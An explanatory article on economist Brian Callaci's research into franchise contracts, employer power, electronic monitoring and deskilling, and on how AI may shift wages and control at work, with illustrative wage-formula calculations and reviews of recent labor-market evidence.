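# Brian Callaci on AI, algorithmic management and the balance of power at work

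## Who is Brian Callaci, and what does he mean by employer power?

Brian Callaci is an economist who studies how companies use contracts, law and technology to control workers, including workers they do not employ. He is chief economist at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly research group in Washington, DC. Most of his research concerns franchising, in which a company such as McDonald's licenses its name and methods to local owners, who run the restaurants and hire the staff. He has also written about employers who use software to time and watch their workers, which is where his work bears on artificial intelligence. Applied to AI, his research suggests that the effect on workers depends heavily on how much power they have relative to the company that introduces it. This is an inference from his research on contracts and other technologies, and he does not argue it at length about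 AI in any of the works described below.

### From union research to antitrust

Callaci came to economics from the labor movement. According to his Data & Society biography, he worked before graduate school as a researcher for Workers United, the hotel and food-service union UNITE HERE, and the union federation Change to Win. He also had what he calls a very minor role, as a mid-level staffer, on the Fight for $15, the union-backed campaign to raise fast-food pay. In a 2026 interview with the podcast Pitchfork Economics, he recalled that his boss there told him to look at franchising. That boss and several of his other mentors had come out of the garment trades, which had a structure very similar to that of fast food. Big brands contract the sewing out to small factories that cannot afford to raise wages by themselves, so a garment union has to take its fight to the brand.

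Callaci received his doctorate in economics from the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2019. Much of his later writing builds on the three chapters of his dissertation, *The Historical and Legal Creation of a Fissured Workplace* (2019). The first is a legal history of how franchise companies lobbied and litigated between 1960 and 1980 for the right to control outlets they did not own. The second is a mathematical model of power inside a franchise chain. For the third, he collected 530 franchise contracts by hand and found that the most restrictive terms were more common in industries with low-wage, relatively unskilled and contingent workforces. He developed the argument further in a journal article, *What Do Franchisees Do?* (2021), and a book for general readers, *Chains of Command* (2026).

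Before joining the Open Markets Institute, Callaci was a postdoctoral scholar at Data & Society, an institute that studies the social effects of technology. There he wrote *Puppet Entrepreneurship*, a report on electronic monitoring in franchises. At Open Markets he has turned to antitrust, the American name for competition law, and often writes with the institute's legal director, Sandeep Vaheesan, about how it might help workers.

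Little of this is about AI. The closest piece is *Digital Scab, Digital Snitch* (2020), an essay for the magazine Phenomenal World about workplace surveillance and algorithmic management (the use of software to schedule, direct, monitor, rate, pay or discipline workers). It mentions AI only in passing. No chapter title in *Chains of Command* refers to AI. Callaci has testified in favor of banning algorithmic price-fixing, but his testimony concerned housing in Portland, Oregon.

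### A worker with two bosses

*How Antitrust Can Help Tame Capital and Empower Labor*, by Callaci and Vaheesan, gives the example of a worker who makes sandwiches at a franchised Subway restaurant. The local owner, or franchisee, hires and pays her and can dismiss her. Subway, the franchisor, decides which sandwiches the restaurant sells and sets their prices. If she and her colleagues form a union, they bargain with the owner, who has no say over the menu or the prices.

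The economist David Weil, a former head of the US Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, coined the term "fissured workplace" for arrangements in which a lead company controls the work but contractors, franchisees or other firms employ the workers. When Callaci wrote his dissertation, for example, McDonald's itself employed 90,000 of the 840,000 people who worked in its restaurants.

A chain controls restaurants it does not own through vertical restraints, which are contract terms that limit how a company at a different stage of the same business may operate. Callaci counted these restraints in *Franchising as Power-Biased Organizational Change* (2018), using the contracts of every franchisor that operated in Wisconsin and had more than 85 outlets nationwide. Of these 530 franchisors, 78 were fast-food chains. Among the fast-food contracts, 95 percent forbade restaurant owners to sell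 unapproved products, 92 percent fixed opening hours and 56 percent set maximum or minimum prices. On average, the chains restricted where owners could buy 78 percent of their supplies. No-poach clauses, which forbid owners in the same chain to hire each other's workers, appeared in 69 percent of the contracts, though some chains had begun to drop them by the time the paper came out.

These terms affect the sandwich maker even though she never signed them. An owner who cannot change the menu, the price, the hours or the supplier has few ways left to make more money, and the main one is to pay workers less or get more work out of each paid hour. Callaci cites a McDonald's owner who complained that the chain's price ceilings were reducing her profits. She said the company told her to "just pay your employees less."

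Her job is also an example of deskilling, the redesign of a job to require less knowledge and judgment, which makes the worker easier to replace. Callaci describes franchised fast-food restaurants as highly mechanized and designed for staff with minimal training. In the industry data he used, average pay was $10.88 an hour and 29 percent of workers had been in their current job for less than a year. These restaurants are also subject to algorithmic management through the cash register. Callaci told Pitchfork Economics that McDonald's can now see which employee at which restaurant was five seconds too slow with a customer, and can tell the owner to do something about it.

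### Monopsony and the wage formula

Economists' standard explanation for why an employer might pay this worker less than she brings in is monopsony. Strictly, a monopsony is a market with one buyer, as a monopoly is a market with one seller. Labor economists now use the word for any labor market in which employers can pay workers less than the value of the output they add, because workers cannot easily leave. The legal scholar Eric Posner writes in *Introduction to the Symposium* (2023) that few such markets have a single employer, but many have only a small number.

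The textbook formula, which is standard economics and not Callaci's own, is:

wage = value of the worker's added output × e / (1 + e)

Here e measures how readily workers leave when pay falls. If cutting pay by 1 percent would eventually shrink the employer's staff by 3 percent, e is 3. Suppose an extra hour of the sandwich maker's work adds $30 to the restaurant's revenue after the cost of ingredients. With e at 3, the wage is $30 × 3/4, or $22.50.

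The missing $7.50 is the cost of raising the other workers' pay to hire one more. Suppose the owner has 30 workers and pays them all the same rate. Hiring a thirty-first increases the staff by about 3.3 percent, so with e at 3 the owner has to raise pay by about 1.1 percent, or 25 cents an hour. The newcomer costs roughly $22.50 an hour, but the other 30 get the 25 cents too, which costs another $7.50. The total is about $30, which is what the newcomer would add, so the owner has no reason to hire more workers or raise pay.

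The wage then depends on e. If workers would leave at the slightest cut, e is very large and the wage is close to the full $30. With e at 9 it is $27, and with e at 1 it is $15. A no-poach clause plausibly lowers e, since it keeps trained Subway workers from moving to other Subways, the jobs they could most easily take. If it lowered e from 3 to 2, the wage would fall to $20 with no change in the work. Callaci relies here on the economists Alan Krueger and Orley Ashenfelter, who argued that such clauses give franchise owners monopsony power over their staff.

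### From monopsony to employer power

Callaci accepts this analysis but thinks it too narrow. In *Workers Are an Untapped Resource for Antitrust Enforcers*, an article for the competition-policy site The Sling, he and Vaheesan list the sources of monopsony that antitrust economists recognize: few employers, the difficulty of finding new work, and workers' attachment to particular kinds of job. They add that virtually all workers are also subject to employer power, however many employers are nearby, and call it "the rule in labor markets, not the exception." Employer power here means an employer's ability to set pay and conditions without losing most of its workers. Callaci and Vaheesan see it in two ordinary features of American jobs. Employers offer terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and under "at-will" employment they can generally dismiss a worker at any time without giving a reason.

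That claim alone doesn't establish employer power, because a worker with three equally good offers can turn down a take-it-or-leave-it contract and lose nothing. The argument also requires that losing this particular job would hurt the worker, and Callaci adds that premise in his work on franchising.

The argument there starts from what he calls the fallback position, a person's next-best alternative if the current arrangement ends. If the sandwich maker's fallback is worth $20 an hour, after allowing for the weeks she might spend looking for work, then at $22.50 she earns $2.50 more than her fallback. Callaci calls the difference an "enforcement rent", because the owner can threaten to take it away. When more people want jobs than can get them, a dismissed worker loses a good deal and the owner loses very little, so the owner can ask for things the worker would otherwise refuse, such as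 a faster pace or a late change of shift. Economists who use this model call the owner's advantage short-side power, because it belongs to whoever is on the scarcer side of a market.

So the same wage can be $7.50 below what the worker produces and $2.50 above what she could get elsewhere. The two theories are slightly at odds, because in the monopsony formula the owner must raise pay to attract a thirty-first worker, while an owner with a queue of applicants need not. Callaci applies monopsony to no-poach clauses and the threat of dismissal to the pace of work. Real labor markets may well contain some of each.

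Bargaining power, in this scheme, is workers' ability to win better terms by quitting, striking or negotiating together. It depends on what they can fall back on if they leave or lose their jobs. In *A Recipe for Worker Power*, Callaci points to 2021 and 2022, when unemployment in the United States was historically low. Workers could easily find other jobs, so dismissal was less of a threat. Wages rose at their fastest pace in a generation, and the lowest-paid workers gained the most.

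### Control over the work

The wage formula takes the $30 as given. It leaves out how hard the sandwich maker works to produce it and who decides how hard she works. If she speeds up enough to add $33 an hour, the formula raises her wage from $22.50 to $24.75, so she shares in the gain. Callaci is concerned with the case where she doesn't. Following the economists Peter Skott and Frederick Guy, he calls a technology "power-biased" when it gives managers better information about workers' effort. In the Phenomenal World essay, he argues that managers can use such technology to get more effort for the same pay, and that profits can rise even if the technology doesn't improve efficiency. If the sandwich maker still earned $22.50 while adding $33, the gap between what she adds and what she earns would grow from $7.50 to $10.50, and she would be more tired.

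For this reason, a study of pay alone can miss much of what Callaci means by employer power. Two restaurants may pay the same hourly rate, but one may let its staff set their own pace while the other times every order.

### The law that decides who the employer is

The formula also has only one employer, who both directs the work and pays for it. At the franchised restaurant, different companies do these two things. If Subway orders a price cut, an hour of the sandwich maker's work might add $28 instead of $30. With e still at 3, her wage would fall from $22.50 to $21. Subway would have made the decision, but it does not employ her and owes her nothing under most labor law.

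American law makes it hard for her to contest this. Callaci and Vaheesan explain that, with limited exceptions, labor law gives workers bargaining rights only against their immediate employer. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 outlawed secondary boycotts, so workers at a franchised restaurant may not take collective action against the chain.

Much of Callaci's historical work tries to explain how franchise chains can control work at their outlets without legally counting as the employer. As he told Pitchfork Economics, most American labor and employment law defines an employee as someone who works under another's control and takes orders. A chain that dictates opening hours, prices and how to greet a customer might therefore expect courts to treat it as the employer. The franchise companies first won wide freedom under antitrust law to impose vertical restraints, above all through the Supreme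 Court's 1977 decision in *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania*. They then persuaded courts and regulators that a chain so tightly controlled was still a collection of separate small businesses under labor law. Callaci calls the result "control without responsibility". The remedy he puts first is joint employment, a legal doctrine under which the chain and the local owner both count as the worker's employer.

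Most economists who study franchising argue instead that it benefits both franchisor and franchisee, because an owner who keeps the restaurant's profits works harder than a salaried manager would, and the contract terms stop careless owners from damaging a shared brand. Callaci accepts much of this, but he objects that these models seem to treat the owner as the person making the food. In a real restaurant, the owner supervises hourly workers who keep none of the profit, and much of the owner's extra effort goes into making them work harder.

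Nick Hanauer, one of the podcast's hosts, comes from a family whose bedding business once had a small stake in a franchise company that sold down comforters. He pressed Callaci on whether a national brand could survive without some control by the franchisor. Callaci replied that the control itself was not his main complaint, and that chains could keep much of it if they also took on an employer's obligations to the people they direct.

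## Does AI's effect on workers depend on the technology or on who holds power?

Callaci has discussed AI and work in at least one interview, The Sling's *Slingshot Episode 28*, from 2026. The episode's description lists "the impact of AI on labor markets" as a topic, along with his new book and his paper on how no-poach agreements affect wages, but it gives none of his conclusions. He also talked on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast about how franchises pioneered worker surveillance. In the Open Markets Institute's 2026 listings, the articles on AI are by his colleagues. The institute's *Op-Eds & Articles* includes an October piece by Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao, who argue that AI companies do not need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Callaci's only article in the institute's *Articles* that year is a January essay with Vaheesan on democracy and the capacity of the state.

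The argument that follows is therefore a reconstruction from his other research, and he might not accept all of it.

### From buying a system to sharing the gains

The argument begins with the employer's choice of what to buy. A call center could use the same language model to answer customers directly, suggest answers to its staff, or grade every call they take, and managers decide which to do. Equitable Growth's *Automated and algorithmic management is already here* similarly describes management software as a way for companies to codify and extend managers' decisions.

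An employer's power over its workers then affects which technology it chooses. Callaci's best historical evidence for this is franchising, a legal invention. He told Pitchfork Economics that national restaurant chains such as White Castle already existed when the founders of franchising started out. White Castle owned its restaurants and employed the people in them. Chains of that kind grew slowly because they had to find their own capital, and they were legally responsible if their workers wanted to unionize or claimed unpaid wages. Franchising solved both problems, and according to Callaci the founders said openly that they wanted to escape the legal liabilities. An employer choosing an AI system can likewise consider how it would affect control over staff as well as output. Callaci made a similar point about monitoring software in his 2020 essay. The franchise history is only partial support,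 though, because franchising also helped chains grow faster, and it is hard to know how far it would have spread for that reason alone.

The same power also affects who gets the money. Callaci said in the podcast that janitors and secretaries at General Motors in the mid-twentieth century worked for the company itself and had a claim on its profits, as production workers did. A cook at a franchised McDonald's has no such claim on McDonald's. He also cited research by Marshall Steinbaum and Sergio Pinto, his co-authors on other papers, which found that franchise owners with a protected sales territory tend to pay higher wages. The protection leaves the owner with more of the profit, and some of it seems to reach the staff. If a chain required its restaurants to use an AI ordering system and then raised its fees by the amount the system saved, neither the owner nor the cook would gain anything.

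Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe interviewed 34 telecommunications call center workers in the United Kingdom and Greece about data-driven technologies at work. The workers had many complaints about the technologies, but they too tended to trace them to the company's culture, its business model and their relations with managers. Interviews like these can show how workers understand a problem, but not whether the same software would have been harmless under a different employer.

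### A wage that falls while output rises

The wage formula makes the argument more precise. The figures here are illustrative, not Callaci's. The sandwich maker adds $30 an hour and e (the measure of how readily workers leave when pay falls) is 3, so she earns $30 × 3/4, or $22.50. If an AI system for taking orders and planning stock raises the output she adds to $36 an hour and nothing else changes, her wage rises to $36 × 3/4, or $27.

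Now suppose the same system makes it harder for her to leave. Perhaps every restaurant nearby has installed something similar and has fewer openings. If e falls from 3 to 1.5, the calculation becomes:

$36 × 1.5 / (1 + 1.5) = $21.60

She adds $6 more in value an hour but earns 90 cents less. The gap between what she adds and what she earns almost doubles, from $7.50 to $14.40. Any value of e below about 1.67 would leave her earning less than she did before the system.

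The system could also make it easier for her to leave. If many employers wanted people who could use it, e might rise to 5, and her wage would be $30. The same gain in output could therefore leave her wage anywhere from $21.60 to $30. This is the best case that power matters more than technology. But the example assumes the change in e, and supporting the argument would take evidence that AI makes workers less able to leave.

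### When AI can do the job

The formula gives a different result when AI replaces the worker's effort. If software can do an hour of her work for $20, an employer has little reason to value that hour at $30. The value of her added output falls to $20, and with e at 3 she earns $15. If reformers then removed every obstacle to changing jobs, e would become extremely large and her wage would rise to about $20, still less than the $22.50 she started with. Making it easier to leave can give her a larger share of what she adds, but it can't restore the $10 in value that her work has lost.

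A union might still keep her pay at $22.50, since it can bargain over the company's total profit. The employer would then make $2.50 less per hour than it would with the software, and would want to replace her if the contract allowed it. How long the union could keep her pay at that level depends on how much a strike would cost the company.

Suppose a company earns $9,000 a day after the cost of materials and pays $5,400 of it in wages, leaving $3,600. A strike that shuts the company down costs it $3,600 a day, because it loses the $9,000 but stops paying wages. Ignoring the price of the software and any customers who leave for good, if AI can keep a fifth of the business running, the company takes in $1,800 a day during the strike, and the cost of the strike falls by half. If AI can keep 40 percent running, the company takes in $3,600, as much as it normally has left after wages, so the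 strike costs it nothing and it would do just as well if it dismissed everyone. The strike threat therefore loses much of its value while the workers still have their jobs.

This gives workers a reason to bargain early, as American dockworkers did when they struck in 2024. Their leader, Harold Daggett, threatened to "cripple" the economy, which depends on goods that arrive by sea. According to Fortune (2026), the dockworkers wanted the ports to guarantee that their jobs would continue to exist. They could demand this because automation had not yet ended their control of a choke point.

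Most workers whose jobs AI might affect are not in a comparable position. Molly Kinder, who researches AI and work at the Brookings Institution, said on the podcast Your Undivided Attention that the sectors most exposed to AI have the lowest rates of union membership in the economy. She calls this "the great mismatch."

### Power, design or displacement

Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer, economists at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, come closest to arguing that AI's effect on workers depends entirely on who holds power. In a webinar hosted by the Economic Policy Institute (2026), they discussed its view that blaming AI for inequality and unemployment diverts attention from the root cause, excess employer power. On this view, the best AI policy is to strengthen workers generally through social insurance, easier union organizing and low unemployment.

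The Economic Policy Institute argues in a report that, in models that include employer power, technological change is "largely neutral" in how it divides the gains from growth. Employers with too much power can use new technology to take a larger share, but the institute treats the imbalance of power as the problem. In the formula, too, the split doesn't depend on how much the worker produces. If the sandwich maker's added output rises from $30 to $36 and e stays at 3, she still gets three quarters of it. But if her added output falls to $20, her pay falls too, because she gets three quarters of a smaller amount. The institute's position therefore also depends on its judgment that AI, like most technological advances, is unlikely to threaten wages and employment directly.

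Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson give the technology itself a larger role. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They sort technological change into five kinds:

- Labor-augmenting technology makes workers more productive at what they already do.
- Capital-augmenting technology improves machines and other equipment.
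- Automating technology moves tasks from people to machines.
- Expertise-leveling technology lets less expert people do work that used to require an expert.
- New task-creating technology gives people work that did not exist before and that calls for new expertise.

According to the paper's abstract, only the creation of new tasks is unambiguously good for workers. The others can hurt some workers even when their employer has no unusual power. A tool that lets a novice do an expert's job may raise the novice's pay, but it also gives the expert more competition. A tool that doubles what each worker produces can leave a company needing fewer workers if its customers don't buy much more.

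Bivens and Zipperer could reply that employers decide which of these tools to buy, so power comes first. This is partly true, but employers can only choose among the systems that developers have built. If most of those systems automate work, an employer in a highly competitive labor market will probably buy them too, because its rivals will. Callaci's earlier work has elements of both views. He strongly emphasizes employer power, but he also uses the idea of "power-biased" technology, which makes the features of a particular system important. That is closer to Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson than to the claim that technology is largely neutral.

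Others expect AI to make both arguments less relevant. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the losses. The economist Anton Korinek goes further, arguing that if companies succeed in building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, it is possible that "labor itself becomes optional for the economy." In the formula, the value of a worker's added output could keep falling as the software got cheaper, and workers would gain less and less from better wage bargaining.

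On this view, new tasks may not protect workers either. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in research summarized by MacKenzie in *New Report*, argues that economists probably underestimate job losses because AI could take over newly created jobs too. In earlier waves of automation, a machine that replaced weavers could not do the office jobs that came later, but a sufficiently general AI system might learn the new work as quickly as people do.

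Amodei has since sounded less pessimistic. A 2026 opinion column carried by ArcaMax reports that he now says automating 90 percent of a job lets people expand the remaining 10 percent until it fills their time. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in May that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. The column predicts that the jobs will mostly remain but get worse. That change would be easy to miss in employment statistics, but Callaci's work on the pace and control of work gives reason to look for it.

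### What has happened to jobs and wages

If the displacement view is right, employment should fall in the jobs AI can do, even where workers have strong bargaining power. If power matters most, workers with good alternatives should gain from AI while those without them lose. If design matters most, the effect on workers should depend on whether a system automates tasks or creates new ones.

The clearest sign of displacement so far is among young workers. Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026) reports that Stanford economists, using payroll data, found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the fields most exposed to AI fell 16 percent in just over a year. These are the entry-level workers Amodei warned about, and the finding is evidence against the view that AI doesn't directly threaten jobs.

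The cause is in dispute. Brookings describes a 2026 study by Iscenko and Millet, who also found a larger decline in job postings in occupations exposed to AI. But the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November, and they argue that it fits the rise in interest rates better. A second 2026 study, by Frank and colleagues, had similar results. Higher interest rates could explain why the decline started without explaining everything that happened later, so these studies weaken the case for displacement by AI but don't refute it.

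The evidence on wages is harder to attribute to either technology or power. José Azar, Mireia Gine and Javier Sanz-Espín used records matching 138 million US workers to their employers, in a December 2025 paper cited by Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*. They found that the arrival of ChatGPT reduced average wages at companies that can substitute AI for labor by 4.5 percent relative to companies that cannot. For someone earning $22.50, that is about a dollar an hour. Under the formula, the value of her added output could fall from $30 to $28.65 while e stays at 3, which would fit displacement, or e could fall to about 2.5 while her output stays at $30, which would fit the power argument. To tell which happened, researchers would also need to know how output per worker and quit rates changed.

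Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and 7,000 workplaces, then matched the answers to government records of earnings and hours. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* reports that they found a precisely estimated effect of zero on both from adopting AI. This is evidence against rapid displacement, but it also means workers got no measurable raise from whatever the tools added to their output. Most Danish workers belong to unions, so the result may not carry over to countries where employers face less resistance.

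Broader American data also showed little sign of disruption from AI in mid-2026. In a July interview with EconoFact (2026), the economist Jed Kolko said that jobs, places and people more affected by AI were mostly faring about the same as the rest, although many small studies had found big effects on productivity. In August, Athreya (2026), the research director of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, judged in *AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring* that the effects on labor and hiring had been muted so far. Big productivity gains without visible wage gains would follow from the power argument, but they could equally mean that the results from small studies have not yet spread through whole companies.

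Announcements by employers suggest more disruption. In May 2026 they gave AI as the reason for 38,579 of 97,006 planned job cuts, or 40 percent, up from 7 percent in January. The figures come from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, as cited by The AI/Labor Report. The economy still added 172,000 jobs in May, and unemployment held at 4.3 percent. The rise since January is steep, but the Challenger figures are weak evidence of displacement because they record the reasons companies give, and a company may prefer to credit AI for layoffs it would have made anyway.

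If AI were already helping employers take a larger part of what workers produce, the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, should be falling. The economist Joel Prakken finds no decline since ChatGPT's release once he corrects the figures for customs duties. In *Kalecki is back from the dead*, Christensen (2026) uses net national income and his own adjustment for the business cycle, and puts the share at 72.0 percent in the second quarter of 2026. From 1963 to 2019 it averaged 78.4 percent and never fell below 75.9 percent.

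The customs duties probably don't explain the difference, because Christensen's measure of income also excludes such taxes. But Prakken starts in November 2022, while Christensen compares the present with the decades before the pandemic, so some of the fall Christensen reports may have come before ChatGPT. Christensen attributes the fall to government deficits, tariffs, war and Federal Reserve policy. One would expect a lower labor share if employers had become more powerful, but neither economist's figures tie it to AI.

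## How do monitoring and deskilling shift control from workers to companies?

Callaci's most direct research on who sets the pace of work is *Puppet Entrepreneurship*, a report on electronic monitoring that Data & Society published in January 2021. It examines which franchise chains claim the right to monitor their outlets remotely, and how independent the local owners in those chains are.

### What the contracts allow

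The report draws on 530 of the 1,029 franchise contracts filed in Wisconsin, a sample Callaci also used in his other research. He found that 79 percent of the 530 contracts gave the chain "independent data access", the right to look into the franchise owner's computers and records without asking the owner.

Callaci reports that remote monitoring was most common where franchise owners had little experience and where vertical restraints already controlled them tightly. On this basis, he distinguishes entrepreneurial franchises, in which the chain treats the owner as a knowledgeable businessperson, from "effort-intensive" ones, in which the owner carries out prescribed tasks while the chain watches. He argues that this distinction could help policymakers decide when a supposedly independent business owner is an employee, and when a chain should share an employer's duties toward the owner's staff.

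The finding counts against one common explanation of franchising, that chains rely on local owners because they know the local market. A chain with that motive would leave decisions to the owners. If it instead makes the decisions in advance and checks that owners follow them, it presumably uses owners for another reason, which Callaci thinks is to supervise workers.

Data access alone doesn't identify the tightly controlled owners, however. Callaci's figures for two industries with very different pay show why:

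| Contract term | Fast food (78 chains) | Professional and technical services (30 chains) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain has access to the owner's data | 83% | 77% |
| Chain sets opening hours | 92% | 20% |
| Chain may set maximum or minimum prices | 56% | 27% |
| Average share of supplies from restricted sources | 78% | 38% |
| Average weekly pay in the industry, 2016 | $291 | $1,749 |

Owners usually pay the chain a percentage of their sales, so almost any chain has a reason to check the sales figures. Callaci's argument depends on the chain having both access and a long list of instructions, a combination much more typical of fast food.

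A contract also records only what a chain may do, not how often anyone at headquarters looks at the data or whether staff would notice. Atz, Eliason and colleagues (2026), in *The Balance of Power in Franchising*, found evidence of a gap between contracts and practice when they surveyed franchise owners in 234 chains. Many owners did not know about restrictions in their own chain's contract. They may have misunderstood it, signed an older and looser version, or never seen the chain enforce it. At most about 1 percent of the owners contacted replied, so the survey can't establish how common this is. But an owner who has never heard of a rule is unlikely to put pressure on staff because of it.

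The same researchers used disclosure documents from 4,500 chains to track changes in the contracts. Between 2009 and 2024, the share of chains that required owners to hand over sales data rose from 70 percent to about 90 percent. The share that gave owners an exclusive territory fell from more than half to about 20 percent. This decline could also affect staff, since owners with protected territories tend to pay more.

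Better technology may help explain why chains now leave owners less freedom. Callaci (2019), in *Why Do Firms Impose Vertical Restraints?*, found that chains spread over more states were less likely to impose four of the six restrictions he studied, apparently because distant outlets are harder to watch. If so, easier monitoring would encourage chains to prescribe more. AI could take this further, because software can review the transactions of thousands of restaurants, which no head office has the staff to do. This is an inference from contracts that predate current AI. Atz and colleagues suggest that chains tighten control for a different reason, to attract private equity buyers.

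### From the operations manual to the shift

In *Chains of Command*, Callaci explains how every McDonald's can be the same when separate businesses run almost all of them. A large part of the explanation is that the work is standardized. The McDonald's operations manual allowed at most 60 seconds for an order and three and a half minutes for the customer's "total experience". About three-quarters of fast-food franchise contracts let the chain rewrite its manual without the franchisee's consent.

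At McDonald's, franchise owners' payroll and sales systems connect to the company's, so headquarters can compare the hours an owner paid for with the orders the staff served.

An owner who falls short can lose the franchise. Callaci argues that live access to the register strengthens this threat because the chain is more likely to notice when an owner falls behind. Other contract terms make losing the franchise more painful. The average contract bars a departing owner from competing with the chain for 19 months, and 93 percent of contracts put the owner's personal assets at risk. Going to court is also expensive, since 91 percent let the chain choose where lawsuits take place. In its review of the book, The American Prospect (2026) describes Bhupinder Baber, who ran two Quiznos sandwich shops in California. He spent 18 months and $100,000 fighting over where and how his case should proceed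 before any court had considered his complaint.

The owner often can't raise prices or look for cheaper suppliers, and so is pressed to save on staffing. Callaci cites research by the economists Francine Lafontaine and Jagadeesh Sivadasan, in which fast-food insiders said that changing schedules and weekly hours was among managers' main ways to keep costs down. He told Pitchfork Economics that everyone who has worked in fast food has heard "If you can lean, you can clean." He added that an owner who learns that an employee was too slow will fire that person without the chain having to ask.

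The chain has a legal reason to deal only with the owner. In 1968 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American union law, ruled that the Southland Corporation was not a joint employer of a franchise owner's staff because it did not control the owner's labor relations. A chain that supervised the cooks directly might be ruled a joint employer, but it is free to monitor the owner. Callaci calls this "refractive surveillance", a term he borrows from the researchers Karen Levy and Solon Barocas for watching one group to learn about another. He writes that vertical restraints turn franchise owners into "human surveillance cameras."

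Contracts and manuals are good evidence of what a chain prescribes, what it can see and how it can punish a franchisee. There is less evidence of how the franchisee then treats the staff. For that, Callaci relies on testimony, an economic model and two studies comparing franchised outlets with outlets owned by the chains. Alan Krueger found lower wages at the franchised outlets, and MinWoong Ji and David Weil found that franchised outlets broke wage and hour laws more often. Both results fit Callaci's account, but a chain presumably watches its own restaurants at least as closely as its franchised ones. The differences therefore suggest that the franchisee's wish for profit matters more than the software.

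### Why better monitoring can lower pay

Monitoring can also change the bargain between the owner and the worker. The threat of dismissal works better when the owner is more likely to notice a slow worker. A simplified version of Callaci's model is:

wage needed = fallback + cost of the effort / chance of being caught

Suppose the sandwich maker from the earlier example has a fallback worth $20 an hour. The other numbers here are illustrative. She would give up 50 cents an hour to avoid the strain of working at the chain's pace, and if she slows down, the owner has a one-in-five chance of noticing and dismissing her. To keep her at the chain's pace, the owner has to pay her $20 + $0.50/0.2, or $22.50 an hour.

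Now the register starts reporting the time of every order, and the worker's chance of being caught rises to one in two. The wage needed to keep her working hard falls to $20 + $0.50/0.5, or $21. Or the owner can keep paying $22.50 and demand a much faster pace, one she would give up $1.25 an hour to avoid. The worker is worse off either way, even though in the first case she may make no more sandwiches than before. This is how power-biased technology, in Skott and Guy's sense, can raise profits without raising efficiency.

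This works only if the software is accurate. Suppose it also flags 30 percent of workers who did keep pace, perhaps because some customers took a long time to order. Slowing down now raises her risk only from 30 to 50 percent, and the owner has to pay $22.50 again. Inaccurate software may therefore save the owner nothing in wages and still get people fired unfairly.

Some people could gain from better monitoring. In standard versions of the model, lower wages lead employers to hire more people, which helps those who are out of work. Accurate records might also protect a hard worker from a manager who plays favorites. Callaci focuses on people who already have jobs.

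Much of the effect may not appear in pay. Callaci points to a study of hospital mergers by Janet Currie, Mehdi Farsi and W. Bentley MacLeod, which found that the mergers affected how hard unionized nurses worked but not their wages.

### Workers who are easy to replace

Monitoring makes an employer more likely to catch a slow worker, and deskilling reduces the cost of dismissing her. A new sandwich maker might add only $15 an hour, half the usual amount, until she has learned the job. If that takes four weeks of full-time work, or 160 hours, replacing someone costs the owner $2,400 in lost output. If the chain redesigns the kitchen so that newcomers need only two days, the cost falls to $240. Likewise, replacing all 30 workers after a walkout would cost $7,200 instead of $72,000.

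Callaci writes that current law lets franchise chains obtain the "intense, deskilled work processes they desire" without the duties of an employer. A franchise owner with more freedom could train staff to do more, or pay them enough to want to stay. Restrictive contracts make those strategies harder to afford, and he argues that chains using these contracts rely on workers' effort rather than their skill.

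His statistical evidence for this is suggestive. The 2019 paper found that restrictive terms were associated with the kind of workforce in an industry, but also with ordinary business considerations such as risk and the difficulty of monitoring. Much of the variation remained unexplained. *Vertical Restraints and Labor Markets in Franchised Industries* (Callaci, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) matched the 530 contracts to job advertisements and found that the restrictions applied to a low-wage workforce. Neither study follows a job before and after a chain simplified it, so neither can show that the contracts caused the deskilling.

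A simple job is also easier to leave. Michael Seid, who runs the franchise consultancy MSA Worldwide, argues in *The Ghost of David Weil and the Machinery of Anti-Franchise Advocacy* that fast-food workers change jobs constantly and can walk across the parking lot to a competitor. He makes this point against Callaci's claim that no-poach clauses hold down wages, but it applies to deskilling too. If the restaurant next door pays the same and is hiring today, the sandwich maker loses little by being fired.

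High turnover is evidence against the claim that workers are trapped in their jobs, but it is less of a problem for Callaci's argument about monitoring. An owner who catches nearly every slow worker needs to pay only slightly more than workers could get if they lost the job, so they have little reason to stay. If the work takes two days to learn, the owner also has little reason to keep them.

### Brand standards and trademark law

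Seid's main objection is that federal trademark law requires franchise companies to control their outlets. Under the Lanham Act of 1946, a company that licenses its name must oversee the quality of what others sell under it. Otherwise it can lose the trademark, which would also hurt the owners who paid to use it. Seid adds that standards for the menu, ingredients and premises leave hiring, firing and daily management to the local owner, and courts look at those decisions when they identify an employer.

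MSA Worldwide's business depends on franchising, and Seid is a former board member of the International Franchise Association, which campaigned against joint-employment rules. He wrote his criticism before reading *Chains of Command*. But his legal point is serious and explains why any franchise involves some control.

Trademark law doesn't explain how much control the chains have. In Callaci's sample, 44 percent of fast-food contracts gave the chain no right to set maximum or minimum prices, and 31 percent lacked a no-poach clause. If trademark law required price controls or no-poach clauses, a large part of the industry would be putting its trademarks at risk. The 60-second order is a harder case because the time limit affects both how long customers wait, which they care about, and how fast the cook has to work.

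Seid is more convincing when he says that chains leave employment decisions to the owner. The International Franchise Association's *Joint Liability Standards* (2025) describes franchise companies as "walking a tightrope" between keeping the product uniform and staying at arm's length from the owner's staff. Callaci would agree that they keep this distance, but he claims that a chain can decide so much else that it largely determines how the owner will treat the staff.

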